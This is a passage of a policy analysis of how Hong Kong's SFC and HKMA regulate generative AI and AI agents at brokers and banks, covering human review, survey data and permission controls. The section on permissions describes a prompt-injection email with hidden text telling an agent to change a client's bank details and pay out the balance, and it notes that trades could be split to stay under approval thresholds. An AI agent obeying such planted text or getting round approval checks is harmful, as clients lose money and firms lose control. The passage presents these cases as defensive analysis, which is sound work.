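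The model is no more likely to make mistakes on the website than in the office, but clients are less able to catch them. An analyst who reads a strange summary can open the original document, while a client may have nothing to compare the answer with and may act on it within minutes.

The broker would also have to meet the development requirements if it connected the website version to its research library to keep the answers up to date, because this would count as customising the model. The requirements would still apply if it made the same connection for its analysts, but it could meet them with lighter measures.

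The two uses may be hard to separate in practice. DigiconAsia observes that an internal summary can affect what clients receive, and expects firms to apply the stricter precautions more widely to be safe. If the model leaves a profit warning out of a summary and an adviser recommends the share based on it, speaking to a human has not protected the client. The circular doesn't make clear whether this counts as using a model to provide advice. A careful broker would require advisers to check the original document before basing a recommendation on a summary.

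Human review causes the most difficulty on the website. If clients ask 500 questions a day and each answer takes three minutes to check, the broker needs 25 hours of staff time a day, and it must either staff a night shift or make clients who write at midnight wait. Yet the FSTB's list of opportunities includes chatbots that give "personalised recommendations" with "24x7 availability". The promotion track therefore conflicts with the SFC's precaution, which makes such a service slow and expensive.

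According to Clifford Chance, the human-review requirement may be flexible depending on the use. A&O Shearman's *Hong Kong SFC issues circular on the use of generative AI* also reports case-by-case flexibility and says that a blanket requirement may be impractical for tasks such as communication surveillance, in which firms scan staff messages for misconduct. Surveillance doesn't give clients investment advice, though, so the requirement would apply only if a firm classed it as high-risk for some other reason. Client chatbots are a harder case because, if the SFC let a broker drop human review, the client's protection would depend heavily on how well the broker had tested the model beforehand.

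Even careful review would not remove all the risk, because the SFC asks reviewers to check factual accuracy, and accurate advice can still be unsuitable. For example, the model might correctly describe a volatile biotechnology share to a retired client who can't afford to lose the money. The broker's ordinary duty to recommend suitable products still applies, so the reviewer needs to know something about the client as well as the share.

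### The policy statement's risks in the circular

The circular deals best with risks inside a single firm. Its provisions on data, cybersecurity, intellectual property, bias, hallucination and model drift are much more specific than the FSTB's general advice. A compliance officer can more easily check whether the firm validated a model or encrypted its data than whether it followed an instruction to have a governance strategy.

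The circular covers transparency less fully. The FSTB wants customers to know how far a firm uses AI to deliver its services and what happens to their data. The SFC's disclosure requirement applies only where clients use the model directly, so a client whose human adviser relies on AI-written research may never learn of it. The HKMA asks banks to let customers opt out of customer-facing generative AI, but the SFC doesn't ask the same of securities firms.

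On financial stability, the SFC acknowledges that firms depend on a few AI suppliers, but its remedy is again for each firm to have a contingency plan. None of the core principles addresses herding, where many firms act the same way at once, and good validation might encourage it if it leads most firms to the same few well-tested models.

The SFC's requirements don't address job displacement. The circular mentions staffing mainly as a benefit, since language models could free employees for more valuable work. This omission is reasonable because the SFC's job is to protect investors and markets, and it has no obvious power over redundancies. The circular also largely leaves out criminals who use deepfakes to deceive the public, because it focuses on attacks against firms' own systems.

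The FSTB fears that small firms will lack access to AI, whereas the SFC fears that access has become so easy that they will adopt AI before they can manage it. Both could be right, because a small broker can afford a subscription to a language model long before it can afford someone to validate one. The SFC said it would consider how to help firms build capacity, but the circular provides no money or shared testing service.

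### Lawyers' assessments and the burden on small firms

Most of the law firms received the circular well. Debevoise praised its "clear and practical guidance" and expected other financial regulators to follow it. The firm considered the circular narrower than the EU's AI Act but more prescriptive. According to A&O Shearman, the industry welcomed being free to use staff from different functions to manage the models. Freshfields considered Hong Kong's approach relatively prescriptive compared with Singapore's, which emphasizes self-regulation.

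Commentators' main concern was cost. Debevoise warned that some firms would need to increase their compliance budgets significantly for 2025 and beyond, and DigiconAsia identified extra spending on training, high-risk uses, validation and supplier checks. The tasks in the circular do take time and expertise, though law firms have an interest in stressing this because they sell compliance help. Much of the cost is fixed. Validating a chatbot takes about as much work for a broker with 1,000 clients as for one with 100,000, so the smaller broker pays far more per client. Lai found a similar worry about model governance among smaller banks in 2026.

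A large asset manager may persuade an AI company to answer detailed questions about its model or accept liability for copyright claims, but a broker with 20 employees will usually have to accept the standard contract. In *Key implications of Hong Kong’s new SFC circular on GenAI Language Models*, Linklaters expects licensed firms to pass some of their obligations on to unlicensed suppliers through contracts. Only firms with enough bargaining power will be able to do this. A&O Shearman thought firms might need further clarification of what the SFC expects when they investigate and monitor suppliers.

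Under the SFC's circular, a firm needs to assess a supplier's own risk management only "to the extent practicable", but should also judge whether the model's output is good enough for the intended use. The firm can judge the output without seeing inside the model. For example, a small broker could write 300 questions typical of its clients and check the model's answers against reliable sources. A model that gets 1% of answers wrong has only about a 5% chance of answering 300 independent questions without a mistake, so the broker could learn a good deal about the model's accuracy.

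However, the broker would have to repeat the test after each material change, and a supplier may update a model every few months. The test would also reveal little about how the supplier stores client data or whether it trained the model on pirated books. The SFC asks the firm to assess these risks and the supplier's promises of compensation, but does not require it to obtain better terms. If the standard contract offers no protection, a small broker can accept the risk, choose another supplier or limit the model to tasks that involve no client data. The last option may be the most realistic for many small firms, and that would leave client-facing AI mostly to their larger competitors.

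## Do human oversight and existing rules still work when firms use AI agents?

The policy statement and the November 2024 circular mostly assume that a model produces output and a person then reviews it. AI agents make that review harder because they carry out steps themselves, and may change a client's record or send an order to the market before anyone checks.

Some companies already trust agents with sensitive work. 第一财经's *金融AI从试点走向规模化* (2026) reports on a panel at that year's FinTech Week, where an executive of Sunrate, a cross-border payments company, said its AI mainly handled customer service chats in 2025. A year later, Sunrate had agents for compliance checks, account opening, payments and currency exchange. These agents planned and carried out tasks within limits the company set.

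### How errors build up

Suppose an agent opens client accounts in 20 steps, such as reading the identity documents, searching for the client in a sanctions list and filling in the account record. It gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors are independent. The chance that it gets the whole task right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so roughly 18 in every 100 accounts would contain at least one mistake. To get 99% of accounts fully right, it would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

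Real errors are rarely independent. An agent that opens the wrong client's file at step 2 may carry out the remaining 18 steps correctly but on the wrong file. An agent may also notice and fix a mistake, so the true figure could be better or worse than 82%. Either way, a firm can't assume that a model that does well on single questions will do equally well on long tasks. The head of McKinsey's Hong Kong office told the same panel that a company would find it hard to accept a process that is only 80% to 90% right.

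Mistakes also matter more when no one checks an AI system's output before the system acts on it. The think tank Our Hong Kong Foundation warned that automatic execution can amplify hallucinations, according to 金融界's *团结香港基金：代理式AI潜力更大 需兼顾赋能与管治* (2026). If a chatbot invents a client's risk rating, the error has no effect until somebody relies on it, but an agent could use the invented rating to choose and buy a fund.

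Having staff check every step the agent takes could be as much work as opening the accounts by hand. If the agent opens 500 accounts a day, each account involves 20 steps, and a person needs one minute to check each step, the checks take about 167 hours, which is a full day's work for 21 people.

### The SFC's survey of large firms

On 2 November 2026 the SFC published its first survey of AI adoption at large firms. The survey, run in July and August, covered 20 financial institutions with 78 licensed affiliates in Hong Kong. All 20 institutions already used AI in some form (李, 2026, *證監會警告AI發展超越監管能力*). The SFC reported percentages, but counts are easier to interpret with so few institutions.

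| Finding | Share | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Used agentic AI in their operations | 30% | 6 |
| Were piloting agentic AI | 25% | 5 |
| Had connected AI tools to internal systems | 90% | 18 |
| Used the most advanced models for cyber defence, or were assessing this | 90% | 18 |
| Expected to speed up AI deployment in the next 12 months | 95% | 19 |

Six institutions are enough to show that some of the city's large firms have moved agents beyond trials, but the sample is too small to estimate a rate for the industry. Even if the SFC had picked the 20 institutions at random from a much larger group, a result of 30% would mean the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. The 78 affiliates add less information than their number suggests, because companies in one group often share systems and policies. The survey also covered large institutions, so it provides little evidence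 about a broker with 20 employees.

The results also don't show how much freedom the agents have. 证券时报's *首份AI应用调查，香港证监会划四大监管重点，AI不能替人背锅* (2026) reports that firms used them mainly to retrieve information, draft content, develop software and run operational workflows, and also for some trading-related activities. The agents' autonomy and the degree of human involvement varied, but an agent that searches a document library counts the same as one that helps to trade. The 18 institutions with connected systems may matter more for oversight than the six with agents, since a model needs a connection to do anything beyond producing text. A connection that only lets a model read files is much safer than one that lets it change them, but the 90% figure doesn't distinguish between the two.

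Firms told the SFC that they struggled to extend their controls to a growing number of applications while keeping accountability clear and people in charge, but nearly all of them planned to adopt AI faster.

### The SFC's revised position

Julia Leung, the SFC's chief executive, said at FinTech Week on the day of the survey that human review of every intermediate step was impractical, according to 金融界's *梁凤仪* (2026). Leung said the SFC would instead focus on human accountability and oversight across the whole workflow. Agents change the risk, Leung said, because they can accumulate and amplify errors over many steps, act without authorisation, and unintentionally disrupt other institutions' operations.

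The SFC would let firms start by giving agents more autonomy for low-impact, reversible work such as back-office processes and surveillance. It expects stricter safeguards, depending on the risk, when an agent advises clients, makes portfolio decisions or executes trades. According to the accompanying announcement, firms should set clear goals, define which data an agent may use and which actions it may take, and have effective ways to monitor it and intervene. These controls should match the agent's powers and potential impact. The SFC states that it does not ask for human approval of every output or action.

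Reversibility is a sensible test because it measures what happens if oversight fails. If an agent files a document in the wrong folder, someone can move it back the next day. If it sells shares in a falling market, the firm can undo the sale only by buying them back at whatever price it can get. Some tasks are harder to classify. An agent that scans staff messages for misconduct takes no irreversible action, but if it misses a case of insider dealing, the harm to other investors may be permanent.

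The commercial pressure to use AI is strongest in advice, where the SFC wants the most caution. An official of the government's investment promotion agency told the 第一财经 panel that Hong Kong managed about US$5.4 trillion of assets and wealth with only some 10,000 people in private banking and wealth management. The comparison is loose, because many of those assets probably belong to institutions that don't use private bankers. The official saw AI as the way to serve the many clients the industry can't currently reach, which means using it for advice. Now財經台's *【證監調查】30%機構已用代理型AI 95%料未來1年加快應用* (2026) reported that Eric Yip, the SFC executive director who oversees licensed firms, said the regulator was considering how investor protection should change when AI takes part in sales, account opening and advice.

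The SFC has not yet turned this position into formal guidance. On 4 September Leung said the SFC was considering whether firms needed more help applying existing principles to agents, according to 香港中通社's *香港金管局參與開發AI工具包 料明年推出* (2026). By 2 November it had decided to develop principles-based guidance, a plan also reported in the headline of Srinivasan's *SFC to issue new guidance for agentic AI on rising tech adoption* (2026). The guidance will draw on the survey and the trials in Sandbox++, the regulators' shared testing scheme. Leung gave no date, and the SFC appears not to have issued the guidance by early December.

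### Continuity or change?

In 2024 the FSTB wrote that AI should complement human judgement, not replace it. AI agents that make decisions themselves could follow this principle if it only requires a human to be accountable for each decision, but not if it requires a human to make the decision.

Officials have mostly addressed who is responsible for what AI agents do, and they have consistently said it is the firm. Financial Secretary Paul Chan said that agents can carry out tasks but that regulatory responsibility stays with the financial institution, according to Now財經台's *【金融科技周】陳茂波:金融機構需承擔AI代理監管責任* (2026). According to 李's *SFC主席：AI無法取代人類問責* (2026), SFC chairman Kelvin Wong said on 30 October that a firm can delegate functions but cannot outsource responsibility, and he made a similar point to wealth managers days later. The HKMA's head of enforcement, Raymond Chan, promised never to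 accept a bank's excuse that a machine caused a failure of internal controls, according to The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026). Leung had told fund managers much the same in 2023.

A second argument for continuity is that the 2024 documents never called for people to check every step. The FSTB wanted precautions in proportion to the risk, and the November 2024 circular requires human review before release only for high-risk uses, and only of the output. A fund manager who lets a junior trader work within a limit of HK$1 million has kept control of the fund, and the same may be true of a manager who gives an AI agent that limit.

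But a firm can be fully liable for a trade that no human considered. Liability gives the firm a strong reason to supervise the agent well and may get the client compensated, but it doesn't mean that a person judged the trade. An agent that decides which documents matter, which checks to run and when to stop is exercising judgement in the ordinary sense of the word. You Yang, a finance scholar at the University of Hong Kong, gave the 第一财经 panel the example of a university expense claim, which may need five signatures, each confirming that somebody takes responsibility. If AI takes over some of the signatures, it becomes difficult to say who the last gatekeeper is.

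The regulators' language has also changed. One of the SFC's four priorities after the survey is to re-examine how firms can put human accountability and oversight into practice as workflows become more autonomous. In an August speech to bankers, the HKMA (2026) noted a growing emphasis on "human-in-the-lead" as well as "human-in-the-loop", which suggests that people should direct a system from the design stage and not only approve its output.

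The case for continuity is convincing on liability, which has not changed, but weaker on oversight. The SFC now accepts that in much routine work the agent will make the individual decisions, while people set the limits, watch the results and step in when something looks wrong. That fits the FSTB's sentence only if "judgement" means judgement about goals and limits. Officials still apply the older meaning to important decisions, at least in what they say. Wong insisted on real and effective human supervision of major decisions about client interests, investments, risk-taking and compliance.

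The speech doesn't amend the November 2024 circular, so a person should still check an agent's investment advice before a client receives it. But the circular fits some of these decisions badly. Its standard high-risk category doesn't mention placing trades, and its main test is factual accuracy, which can't be applied to an order to buy 10,000 shares. The reviewer needs to know whether the order matches the client's instructions, whether the client can bear the loss and whether the agent has already placed the same order. A firm should probably choose to class an agent that places trades as high-risk, but it would then have to work out for itself what the reviewer should look for.

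### Permissions and second checks

Before Leung's speech, the SFC had already described two practical controls in its circular of 2 June 2026 on cyberattacks that use AI. The circular builds on the core principles of November 2024, and its measures include limiting the permissions of AI tools and having a second person check high-impact actions.

Suppose an agent at a broker reads clients' emails and updates their records. An attacker sends an email with hidden text that tells the agent to change a client's bank details and pay out the balance. A well-trained model may ignore the instruction, but the broker can't be sure it will. If the agent has permission to read bank details but not to change them, the attack fails whatever the model does. If the agent's job requires changing them, a person must approve each change first. Both controls also protect against the model's own mistakes, because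 neither depends on the model being right.

A second check of only the final action also takes much less time than reviewing every step. In the earlier illustration, a person who spends one minute on the final action for each of 500 accounts needs a little over eight hours a day, compared with 167 hours to review every step. If that person catches 90% of the faulty tasks, the share of all tasks that get through with a fault falls from 18% to about 2%. If they catch only half, it falls to 9%. How many they catch depends on what they can see. Someone asked to approve a payment, with no record of the 19 steps before it, can do little more than confirm that the form is complete.

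Approval thresholds can also miss large orders that are split into smaller trades. If a firm requires approval for trades above HK$1 million, an agent could place 50 trades of HK$900,000 without triggering a check, and it might split the order this way only to get a better price. The limits need to apply to totals over an hour or a day as well as to single actions.

None of this does much to address Leung's concern that agents may disrupt other institutions, since a firm can limit its own agents but can't see how they will interact with other firms' agents. Leung said that the SFC was strengthening intelligence-sharing with other Hong Kong authorities and leading work among Asia-Pacific securities regulators on operational incidents and large scams that may spread across borders. The SFC also plans a cybersecurity framework with basic requirements for all licensed firms and stricter ones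 for those at higher risk. The main theme of *Regulators must think bigger to tackle tech risks, says Hong Kong SFC* (Lai, 2026) is the call for global co-operation. Agents that work as intended but all sell at once would require other measures, since these plans mainly concern attacks and breakdowns.

### The HKMA's discussion paper and Project Noor

Banks face the same questions, and the HKMA put several of them to the industry in a discussion paper, also on 2 November. The HKMA asked how banks should govern agents, who should be responsible for what, whether Hong Kong needs a central register of trusted agents, and whether to set "Know Your Agent" standards, according to 金融界's *香港金管局公布四项金融科技措施 涵盖AI代理及跨境支付等* (2026).

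"Know Your Agent" echoes "know your customer", the rule that a bank must establish who its clients are. For example, if a client's software agent instructs a bank to transfer HK$200,000, the bank has to know whom the agent represents, whether the client authorised it to make payments of that size, and whether someone has tampered with it. The SFC's permission limits don't help much with a client's agent, because they apply to agents that a firm controls.

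A register could spare each bank from vetting every agent alone, which would help small banks most. But it would be hard to keep accurate, because a developer may replace the model behind an agent every few months. A bank that relied on an old entry would then in effect be trusting a different product. Banks could also become less careful if they treated an entry as a guarantee.

The HKMA paired the paper with Project SAGE. *Know your agent* (Cheng, 2026) describes the project as an initiative on the governance and security risks of agents that conduct financial transactions. A panel of experts from finance, payments, professional services, technology and universities will consider testing more uses of agents in controlled settings and explore standards that let different agents work together.

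The response has been favourable so far. Our Hong Kong Foundation welcomed the attempt to promote agents and govern them at the same time. The worry Lai reported about model governance at smaller banks is more serious for agents than for chatbots, because a bank has to test an agent's sequences of actions and the permissions behind them as well as its answers. The McKinsey executive on the 第一财经 panel estimated that for every dollar a company spends on AI technology, it needs to spend another two or three on redesigning processes, reorganising and training staff. McKinsey sells that kind of help, but if the estimate is roughly right, the software will cost firms less than the other changes needed to adopt agents.

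The HKMA is developing a toolkit that may make some of the testing easier. In September its chief executive, Eddie Yue, said the toolkit would help banks and regulators assess whether a particular use of AI is reliable, 香港中通社 reported. The HKMA is working on it with the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and the Saudi Central Bank. Yue expected to test a prototype in the last quarter of 2026 and hoped to release the toolkit to banks in early 2027. The report doesn't name the project, but the description closely matches Project Noor.

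A shared toolkit would help a small bank that can't afford to design its own tests, but it is less clear how much it will help with agents. CCAF's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from a research centre at Cambridge, also presents Noor as a project on explainability, which usually means explaining a single result. To find out why an agent sent money to the wrong account, a bank would have to reconstruct the whole chain of steps and identify where the agent went wrong.
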